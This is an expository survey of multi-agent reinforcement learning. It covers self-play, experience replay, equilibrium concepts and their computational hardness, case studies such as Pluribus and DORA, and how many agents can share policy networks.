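# Self-play and experience replay for training many interacting reinforcement-learning agents

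## Reinforcement learning when the other players also learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the outcome of each agent's action depends on what the others do, as in backgammon, poker, team video games and road traffic.

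In practice, training many interacting agents often relies on self-play and experience replay. In self-play, an agent practises against current or past copies of itself. In experience replay, it learns repeatedly from stored records of earlier play. Replay comes from research on single learners and assumes that the environment responds to an agent's actions in the same way over time. This assumption fails when another agent is also learning, because that agent's behaviour changes.

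### A crossing with one learner

Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, use two cars at an intersection as their running example. The version here, with an unmarked crossing and invented numbers, introduces the vocabulary. Every second, each car either goes or waits. If one goes while the other waits, it gets across and earns 1, and the other can cross safely a second later and also earn 1. If both go, they crash, each loses 10, and the game ends. If both wait, nothing happens and they choose again.

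The *state* is the situation at a given second: contested, clear, or over. Going and waiting are the *actions*, and the points are the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into probabilities of actions. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a point earned one second later counts as 0.9 points. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

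Suppose the second car never learns and always waits. The first car should then go, because going is worth 1 and waiting a second before going is worth 0.9. With one learner and fixed surroundings, the problem is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

An agent that does not know these numbers can estimate them by Q-learning. The method relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action under the best policy equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After each step, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent tries every pair infinitely often, the estimates converge to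 the true optimal values.

Most interesting games have far too many states for a table, so a neural network with weights θ stands in for it. Training then minimises a squared error between the network's output and a target y:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\big[(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big]$$

When s′ ends the game, y is r. D is the collection of recorded steps, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which the training program holds fixed for a while so that the target does not shift with every update. The target still depends on the network's own earlier estimates, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where the right answers are fixed beforehand.

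### What a replay buffer does

The name "experience replay" comes from Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Basic Q-learning used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are costly to obtain. Two decades later Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, joined the idea to a deep network that learned video games from raw pixels. Their procedure repeats four steps:

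1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value or, with a small probability, a random one.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, the newest entry overwrites the oldest.
3. It draws a batch of 32 stored transitions at random.
4. It computes the target y for each and changes the weights by one gradient step on the loss.

The replay buffer held the latest million frames of a ten-million-frame run. Training sampled 32 stored transitions for every new one, so replay improved data efficiency by using each transition 32 times on average before it dropped out of the buffer.

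Random drawing also reduces the correlation between training examples. Consecutive moments of a game look almost alike, so a batch of them is little more than one example repeated. Replay also damps feedback between the policy and its training data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so its new data come mostly from the left side of the screen. If the preferred action switches to the right, the data switch too, and the weights can oscillate or diverge. A buffer damps this by averaging over many past versions of the policy. The resulting agent beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and beat an expert human on three. Those results are long out of date, but the four steps are still the standard description of replay.

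Replay requires a method that can learn *off-policy*, meaning from data that other or older policies produced, whereas an *on-policy* method learns only from data the current policy has just produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the old policy took next. If a car waited at the contested crossing and then found it clear, the record is good evidence about the crossing regardless of why the car waited.

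Because a network generalises, training it on many bad old actions can spoil its estimates for good ones. Lin therefore skipped stored actions that the current policy would rarely choose. For Q-learning, probability cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.001 worked about equally well, but replaying everything worked badly. A companion method that estimated the value of the current policy was much more sensitive and did best with a cut-off of 0.2. Lin also noted that replay requires the laws governing the agent's environment to stay fixed, or at least not change quickly, because otherwise old experience becomes irrelevant or even harmful.

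### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through action values and adjust the policy itself, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected in that state and less likely if it turned out worse. The size of that surprise is the *advantage*, Â. The best-known example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts among the most popular on-policy algorithms. PPO plays for a while with the current policy, makes a few passes over that batch, discards it and plays again. During those passes the policy drifts away from the one that collected the data, so PPO multiplies each advantage by an *importance weight* ρ, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability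 under the old one. It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one falls to 0.8 times as likely.

Clipping greatly improved PPO's performance on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though the negative average was due to a very low score on one task. They also compared PPO on 49 Atari games with ACER, a policy-gradient method that, unlike PPO, uses replay. PPO had the higher average score over the whole of training on 30 games, and ACER on 18. Over the last hundred episodes, ACER was ahead on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO therefore did not clearly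 do worse for discarding old data, even with a single learner in a fixed environment, where replay should help most.

### A second learner at the crossing

When the second car also learns, the formal setting is a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It consists of n players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function for each player, and a discount factor. All players act at once, and the next state and each player's reward depend on their joint action. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version in which each player receives only its own observation and not the full state, as in poker. A Markov game with one player who sees the full state is a Markov decision process.

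What does the first car face in such a game? It controls only its own action, so the chance of each next state, from its side, is an average over what the second car might do:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The second car's policy π₂ is part of the first car's environment. If the second car goes with probability q, going is worth (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−10) = 1 − 11q to the first car. This value is 1 while the second car always waits, but falls to −10 once the second car has learned always to go. The first car should then wait, which is worth 0.9.

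The road, the rules and the rewards are the same as before, but the first car's learning problem has changed. Researchers call this kind of change *non-stationarity*. Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed environment, and two learners can cycle through the same strategies as each adapts to the other. Non-stationarity also violates Lin's condition for replay, since the first car's buffer may still be full of transitions in which going earned 1.

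A player's best policy depends on the other players' policies, which change as they learn, so game theory defines "best" relative to those policies. A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. For example, a car's best response is to go if the other car always waits, and to wait if the other car always goes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own.

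The crossing has two equilibria in which one car always goes first and the other always gives way. In a third, each car goes at random, with a probability of about 0.06 per second. Neither can do better by going more or less often, and each can expect a return of about 0.35, far below the 1 and 0.9 that the cars get when one reliably yields. An equilibrium can therefore be a poor result for every player, even though no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

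How much this matters depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a *zero-sum* game the rewards always add to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as in backgammon or Go. In a fully *cooperative* game all players receive the same reward. In a *general-sum* game the rewards need not add to zero. The crossing is a general-sum game because both cars lose from a crash, yet each would rather cross first.

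### Practising against oneself

A beginner that trains against a fixed expert loses almost every game and learns little about which moves were better, while a learner facing a fixed weak opponent stops improving once it can beat that opponent. Self-play avoids both problems by training the learner against its own policy, so the opponent starts at the learner's level and improves with it. Each game can also supply training data from both sides.

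Self-play is almost as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described a program that played against another version of itself. One version adjusted its evaluation of positions after every move, while the other kept its evaluation fixed for the whole game. When the learning version won, the fixed version took over its settings. The fixed version was what is now called a *checkpoint*, a frozen copy of a policy. Samuel found self-play especially useful early in learning, and reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine time were enough for the program to play better than its programmer. The program also stored past positions, but it used them to look up scores, not for replay in the later sense. To save space, it recorded every position as if Black were to move, swapping the colours where necessary. Modern self-play uses much the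 same trick to let one network play both sides.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an IBM backgammon program that trained a neural network through self-play. The network chose the moves for both sides from the start, when its weights were random. It played so badly at first that games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces, and after 200,000 games a version given only the raw board played at a strong intermediate level. Adding hand-designed input features improved it further. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1, which also searched a little way ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

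Attempts to repeat the backgammon success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Many researchers believed that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a learner to explore, until the program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook built around programs like AlphaGo, treats self-play as one of the four core technologies that let programs play better than the best humans.

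Self-play and experience replay have each worked without the other. TD-Gammon used self-play and learned on-policy from the games it had just played, with no replay buffer. The Atari agents learned from a replay buffer in games where no opponent was learning.

The simplest alternative to self-play is *independent Q-learning*, in which each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) tested it with hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a small grid. Independent hunters did far better than random ones. Two hunters that shared one policy, or replayed each other's successful chases, learned faster than independent hunters but ended with the same performance. Hunters that told each other what they currently saw ended with better performance than independent ones, provided they could see far enough. When a capture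 required two hunters together, those that could sense their partner reached a level of performance that independent ones could not.

Pooling information between agents does not always help. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and centralised learners on a predator–prey grid, varying the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage, and fully independent learning frequently beat it.

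## Setting the target for two players and for more

Before choosing an algorithm, a trainer has to decide what counts as a good final policy. With several learners, that depends on who else is playing, which the trainer often doesn't know in advance. This problem has a clear solution in two-player zero-sum games but not in most others.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

Let V(μ, ν) be the first player's expected return when it plays policy μ and the second player plays ν. The second player then receives −V(μ, ν). The first player can look for the policy with the best worst case, and the second for the policy that keeps the first player's best case as low as possible. According to the minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1928, both searches arrive at the same number, the value v of the game:

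$$\max_\mu \min_\nu V(\mu,\nu) = v = \min_\nu \max_\mu V(\mu,\nu)$$

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) states the same equality for Markov games, where it holds from every state.

Suppose (μ\*, ν\*) is a Nash equilibrium. Since ν\* is the second player's best response to μ\*, any other policy the second player chooses leaves the first player with at least as much, so V(μ\*, ν) ≥ v for every ν. The first player therefore guarantees at least v by playing μ\*, without knowing who the opponent is.

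Equilibria are also interchangeable. If (μ′, ν′) is another equilibrium, then V(μ\*, ν′) equals v, because μ\* guarantees the first player at least v and ν′ limits the first player to at most v. Neither player can improve on v by switching, so (μ\*, ν′) is an equilibrium too. A trainer can therefore find one equilibrium through self-play and use its strategy against an opponent who independently found a different one.

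Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average if the players swap sides or neither side has a built-in advantage. However, it may not win much. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, which only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock. In more complicated games, an equilibrium policy does gain points from a weak opponent's mistakes. A policy that targets those mistakes can win more, but opponents can then exploit it.

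*Exploitability* measures a policy's distance from this target. It is how far below v a best-responding opponent can push the policy's return, and it is zero at equilibrium.

### What a third player changes

Even with two players, the equilibria of the crossing from the previous section are not interchangeable, because the game is not zero-sum. If each car follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they crash. Adding a third player can make the game zero-sum without removing this problem. If a bystander with no choices receives the negative of the two cars' combined reward, the rewards sum to zero, but the cars can still follow different equilibria and crash.

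Brown and Sandholm illustrate the difficulty with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but the whole pattern can rotate, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

Three players each choose an hour mark on a clock face and score the distance in hours to their nearest rival. At equilibrium they are evenly spaced and each scores 4. If each player works out an equilibrium alone, they may choose different ones. For example, the first might pick the pattern 12, 4, 8 and stand at 12, the second 1, 5, 9 and stand at 5, and the third 2, 6, 10 and stand at 6. The second and third players then score only 1 each, although both followed an equilibrium correctly, and the second could raise its score to 3 by moving to 3 o'clock. If all three choose hour marks at random,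 they are evenly spaced in only one game in 72 on average.

With more than two players, if each player chooses an equilibrium separately, their strategies may not form an equilibrium together. A player can also lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy, as Facebook AI noted when announcing Brown and Sandholm's poker program. Getting everyone to the same equilibrium is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. Self-play can hide this problem because copies from one training run have all learned the same conventions.

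### How hard equilibria are to find

Even finding one equilibrium can be hard. In a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs fit in a table, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Computer scientists proved in 2009 that the problem is PPAD-complete without the zero-sum condition. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In its model problem, the searcher knows one end of a path in a vast network of one-way paths and must find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, but no such method is known.

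A zero-sum game between two teams can be harder to solve than one between two players. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team, when teammates share a goal but choose their actions separately, as in bridge. If teammates can communicate without limit, the team counts as one player. Brown and Sandholm classify the five-against-five video game Dota 2 as a two-player zero-sum game for this reason.

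Playing over many steps does not make the problem easier either. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in discounted two-player games with perfect information, when policies depend only on the current state.

Perhaps an approximate equilibrium would do, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching policy. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that for some fixed ε, even finding one of these takes time of roughly n raised to the power log n in a two-player game with n actions each. The proof assumes that PPAD's path problem needs nearly exponential time. Under the same assumption, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that for every ε below 1, there is some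 fixed number of players at which the problem becomes just as hard. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, so any set of policies is an equilibrium to within 1. The polynomial-time methods the paper lists guarantee an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three, which works out at about 0.89 for ten. With ten players, one might therefore still gain 89% of the payoff range by switching, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

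Preprints from 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a better-known relative of this assumption. Deng and colleagues explain that the reported algorithms do not directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows speedups of that size.

These worst-case results count against any claim that a training method finds an equilibrium quickly in every game, but a particular game may still be easy. In *potential games*, such as choosing routes on congested roads, a single function tracks what any player gains by switching strategies. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) gives an algorithm that learns Nash equilibria in a class of potential games from a polynomial number of samples.

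### Weaker targets: correlated equilibria

A traffic light would solve the crossing problem by picking one car at random each second, showing it green and showing the other red. The car on green does best to go, because the other is waiting, and the car on red does best to wait, because going would cause a crash. Each car's expected payoff is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, compared with 0.35 in the equilibrium where each car decides at random whether to go.

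The light makes the players' actions depend on a shared random signal. The result is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by any rule of the form "when told to do this, do that instead". In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a player only has to be unable to gain by ignoring the signal altogether and committing in advance to a policy of its own. For a joint policy π, approximate coarse correlated equilibrium means that

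$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'$$

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' part of π. A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequality with the extra condition that the players randomise independently, as Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, note. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

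Rock-paper-scissors shows how weak the coarse version can be. Suppose the signal is the same move for both players, chosen uniformly at random. If both follow it, they always tie. A player who ignores the signal still averages zero, because the opponent's moves look evenly random, so the coarse condition holds. But a player whose signal is rock knows that the other will also play rock, and would win by switching to paper.

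These targets are attractive because independent learners can reach them. *Regret* is the difference between what the best single fixed action would have earned over all past rounds and what the learner earned. Suppose every player's average regret shrinks towards zero, and the players then draw one past round at random and all repeat their actions from it. On average, no player would do much better by committing to a fixed action instead, which is the coarse condition. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) gives the standard rate for one-shot games: if regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, the error shrinks like 1/√T. In two-player zero-sum games, the same procedure leads to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee covers play averaged over all rounds, so the latest policies may still cycle.

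Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium remain the usual substitutes for Nash equilibrium, as in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026). They suit a trainer who controls all the players and can give them a common signal, but they are less useful against unfamiliar opponents, who will not receive that signal.

### Joint actions multiply

Even when a trainer knows how to reach the target, it may need an impossible amount of data. Ten players with five actions each have 50 individual actions but 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. A Q-table with an entry for every joint action has that many entries per state, and an eleventh player multiplies the number by five. Jin and colleagues call this exponential growth the *curse of multiagents*.

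Their remedy, V-learning, has each player estimate only how good a state is, without a separate estimate for each joint action. Each player also keeps a small learner for every state and time step, called an adversarial bandit algorithm, which chooses among that player's own actions. At each step the player does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current policy for that state, then observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
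2. It moves its estimate for the state a little towards r + V(s′), plus a bonus that is larger for rarely visited states.
3. It passes r + V(s′) to the bandit algorithm as the result of the chosen action, and the algorithm returns an updated policy for that state.

Adversarial bandit algorithms keep regret low even if an opponent sets the payoffs, so a player can use one while the other players are also learning. No player needs to see what the others did.

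For games with S states that last H steps, V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium within about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where A is the largest number of actions available to any one player. The best earlier method needed about H⁴S²/ε² times the number of joint actions. In the ten-player example, A is 5 and there are 9,765,625 joint actions. Finding a correlated equilibrium with V-learning takes about A times as many episodes as finding a coarse one. In two-player zero-sum games, the H⁵SA/ε² bound also applies to finding a Nash equilibrium.

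This saving comes with drawbacks. The known lower bound grows only as H³, so in a game of 100 steps the guarantee could be 10,000 times too pessimistic, or the method 10,000 times slower than necessary. V-learning also does not produce an ordinary policy. The players use a shared random seed to pick a past training episode, and at each step they play the policies they had on some earlier visit to the current state. They therefore have to store every policy they used during training.

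Later methods make different trade-offs among these drawbacks. Li and colleagues' algorithm for two-player zero-sum games outputs an ordinary policy and handles long games better, but its many-player version again depends on the number of joint actions. Cui and colleagues avoid that dependence and extend the idea to state spaces too large for a table, using policy replay, which gathers fresh data from stored policies. Q-FTRL, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, depends on the sum of the players' individual action counts, which is 50 in the example. It is an open question whether this can be improved for many players.

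Special structure in the game can also help. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which each player's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of everyone else's. A variant of V-learning again avoids dependence on the number of joint actions.

V-learning's guarantee is for games of fixed length. For discounted games, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) proved in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that independent learners cannot reach even the weaker target, an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium, in polynomial time. The proof again assumes that solving PPAD's path problem takes nearly exponential time.

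### Pluribus: success without a guarantee

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm tested how much the missing guarantees matter in practice. Their program Pluribus played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. They wanted it to consistently beat the best human players, rather than to reach any kind of equilibrium.

Pluribus learned a rough strategy for the whole game by self-play, with no human data. To make the game manageable, it considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treated similar hands as identical. In each round of training, the algorithm simulated a hand, picked one player and calculated how much better that player would have done with each action it had not taken. It added these differences to running totals of regret and chose high-regret actions more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy from this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium, but that convergence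 is not guaranteed with six players. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and cost about $144 in cloud computing.

During a match, Pluribus refined the rough strategy by searching ahead from its current position. In the search, each player could continue with the rough strategy or with a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising, so a plan that worked against only one of these four strategies would score badly.

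Brown and Sandholm ran two trials of 10,000 hands each against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. Pluribus won 48 big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per thousand hands when one copy played five professionals, with a standard error of 25, and 32 when five copies played one professional, with a standard error of 15. They tested only whether Pluribus was profitable, using a one-sided test. A two-sided 95% interval for the first trial would run from about −1 to 97, so that result alone is not overwhelming evidence, but Pluribus came out ahead in both trials.

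### DORA: strong with two players, out of step with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and all move at once. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained on the version without negotiation.

DORA used one network to propose 50 candidate actions per player and another to estimate the value of the resulting positions. It approximated an equilibrium among the candidates, drew its actions from it, stored the results in a replay buffer and trained both networks on them. To find actions that the proposal network had missed, it tried small changes to good candidates and added the best response it found. With 50 candidates each, two players have 2,500 combinations to evaluate. Seven players have about 781 billion, so DORA could evaluate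 only a sample of the combinations.

In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games. Extra search during play reduced that only to 85.8%. DORA outperformed top human players but was still far from an equilibrium, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games did not apply to it.

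In seven-player games, an agent's results depended on which other agents were playing. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another, where equally good agents would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human data. The "human-initialised" agent started from networks trained on human games and improved through a similar kind of self-play.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
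|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second DORA run | 7.5% |
| a second DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |
| human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot did not do well against six copies of DORA, which suggests that DORA was not simply weak. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had learned to play well within an equilibrium very different from the human one. Diplomacy rewards temporary alliances, and an order to support an ally's move works only if it matches the move exactly, so a newcomer with different habits will often support the wrong move. The most direct evidence is that two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed still did badly when playing with each other, though two runs are a small sample.

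Poker gives players much less to coordinate on than Diplomacy does, which may be why Pluribus did not run into this problem. In Diplomacy, starting self-play from human play led it to an equilibrium that also worked against human-like opponents. The follow-up work, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), also started from human data.

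### Choosing a target

The right target depends on the game and on who will be playing after training.

| Game | Reasonable target | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, or two teams that each act as one player | Low exploitability | Beating strong opponents does not show that exploitability is low |
| Fully cooperative, with all players trained together | The highest shared return | The players may fail with partners from outside the training run |
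| General-sum, with a trainer who controls every player | A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with good returns | The players need a shared signal |
| Potential games, such as route choice | A Nash equilibrium | It may be a poor outcome for everyone |
| Three or more players, or general-sum, with strangers | High return against a specified range of likely opponents | There is no guarantee outside that range, and human data may be needed to match human conventions |

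## Deciding what the players share

After choosing a target, the trainer has to decide how many networks to train. A single network can control every player, taking in each player's own observation and returning that player's action. This is called *parameter sharing*. Every player can also have its own network, or players with the same role can share one. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots running a restaurant. It would be wasteful for each cook to learn separately how to chop ingredients, but cooks and waiters have little to learn from each other.

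In a competitive game, whether the players share a network also affects whom they practise against. If they do, each player faces its own current policy, as in TD-Gammon. Otherwise, it faces another learner whose policy may have developed quite differently.

### What each arrangement costs

Sharing networks reduces the memory needed to store them. A typical network in Christianos and colleagues' experiments has about 18,000 weights. At that size, 200 players need 3.6 million weights if each has its own network, 72,000 if they share four networks by role, and 18,000 if they all share one.

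The players make the same number of decisions per step however many networks they use, but a computer can process all the observations for one network in a single batch, while 200 networks require 200 small calculations. With 30 players, training one network per group took little more than half as long as training one per player. With 200 players, Christianos and colleagues found it infeasible to train a separate network for each.

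Sharing a network also yields more training data from each game, because a network that controls 30 players learns from all 30 instead of just one. But sharing tends to make the players behave alike.

To find suitable groups, Christianos and colleagues first let the players act at random. They then train a small model to predict each player's next observation and reward from its current observation and action, plus a short code learned for that player. A clustering algorithm groups players with similar codes, because they face similar dynamics and rewards. The table gives the best average returns, where higher is better.

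| Task | One network per player | One per group | One for all | One for all, with identity input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, 30 players, 5 colours | −401 | −372 | −1,438 | −547 |
| Coloured landmarks, 200 players, 4 colours | infeasible | −2,523 | −6,825 | −4,086 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, 2 types | 0.3 | 32.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| StarCraft II battle, 10 units, 3 types | 72 | 179 | 129 | 168 |

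In the landmark task, players must reach the landmark of their own colour but cannot see what colour they are, so a plain shared network is bound to fail. The warehouse result is more informative. Robots in that task earn a reward only when they deliver a correct shelf, which rarely happens by chance, and robots with separate networks almost never learned to do it. Sharing let each robot learn from the others' rare successes.

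The results of other comparisons also depend on how different the players' jobs are. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) found that one shared network beat separate ones in foraging and StarCraft tasks, where players mostly do the same thing. Separate networks won when each player controlled a different part of a simulated robot's body. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) similarly concludes that tasks with more varied roles favour separate networks. The difficulty of the task matters too. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), separate networks learned much faster on easy StarCraft tasks but failed completely on the hardest ones.

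One network per role is a reasonable compromise, but it can fail when players with the same role need to behave differently. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained two drones and two observers to catch moving targets. Using a separate network for each player gave an average reward of 125, compared with −4 for one network per role. The standard deviations were 142 and 25 respectively, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Similarly, grouping players before training cannot separate identical players that will later need different jobs. The method in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore repeatedly measures the differences between players and regroups them during training.

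### Getting different behaviour from one network

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a very simple game to show when identical policies must fail. Two players each choose action 1 or 2, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both follow the same policy and choose action 1 with probability α, their expected reward is

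$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Two different policies can earn a reward of 1 every time. The crossing has the same problem. If both cars see the same scene, a shared network gives them the same probability of going, so it cannot reliably make one car go while the other waits.

The usual remedy is to add an input that differs between players. One such input is a *one-hot* identity, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the player's own position. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches one to every observation so that players sharing a Q-network can take on different roles. A role input works the same way, except that all players with the same role receive the same input.

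Another option is to give the network the weights in each player's reward function, such as a driver's penalties for delays and crashes. One network can then produce both hurried and cautious drivers, as in the driving simulator Gigaflow. This also works when players are added, whereas a network built for 16 one-hot identities cannot represent a seventeenth.

An identity input lets the network behave differently for each player, but the network may still not learn to do so. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two games in which n players choose among n actions. In the first, a player earns 1/k if k players, including itself, chose its action, so the players should all choose different actions. In the second, players earn the full reward of 1 only if they all choose the same action. Players could see everyone's previous choices.

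| Game | Players | Separate networks | One network | One network with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose differently | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Choose differently | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Choose the same | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Choose the same | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 players, the separate networks scored 0.64 at choosing differently, the same as the average for players who choose uniformly at random, 1 − (15/16)¹⁶. Random play would earn about 0.07 in the other game. The separate networks had therefore learned almost nothing in either game. The shared network did worse than random at choosing differently because its players all chose the same action.

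The identity input seems to help so little because the players' updates conflict. Tessera and colleagues found that a change that improved one player's behaviour made another's worse. A network that received only the identity, with no observation, was better at making the players choose differently from one another. Christianos and colleagues had already tried enlarging the shared network in proportion to the number of colours in the landmark task, but this did not solve the problem. This suggests that the trouble is interference between players rather than a lack of capacity.

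Tessera and colleagues' solution is a *hypernetwork*, a network that takes in a player's identity and outputs the weights of that player's policy network. It performed as well as separate networks on a task that needed distinct roles, and as well as a shared network on StarCraft-like battles. It needs more weights than separate networks when there are few players, but its size stays almost constant as the number of players grows from 4 to 1,024.

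*Prism* reduces the number of parameters each player needs of its own by factorising each weight matrix as W = U diag(s) Vᵀ. All players share U and V, and each player adjusts some of the entries of s. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, each player needs at most 128 numbers of its own, compared with the 16,384 weights of an ordinary layer.

### Taking in a varying number of others

A player's network also needs a way to take in information about the other players, whose number may change. For example, a car might observe ten numbers about each of the other cars, such as its position and speed.

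The simplest method is to join all these numbers into one long list. With 100 other cars, the list has 1,000 entries, and a first layer of 128 units needs 128,000 weights. The list has a fixed length, so the trainer must set a maximum number of cars and leave unused places blank. If two cars swap places in the list, the input changes even though the traffic hasn't, so the network has to learn that both orders describe the same traffic.

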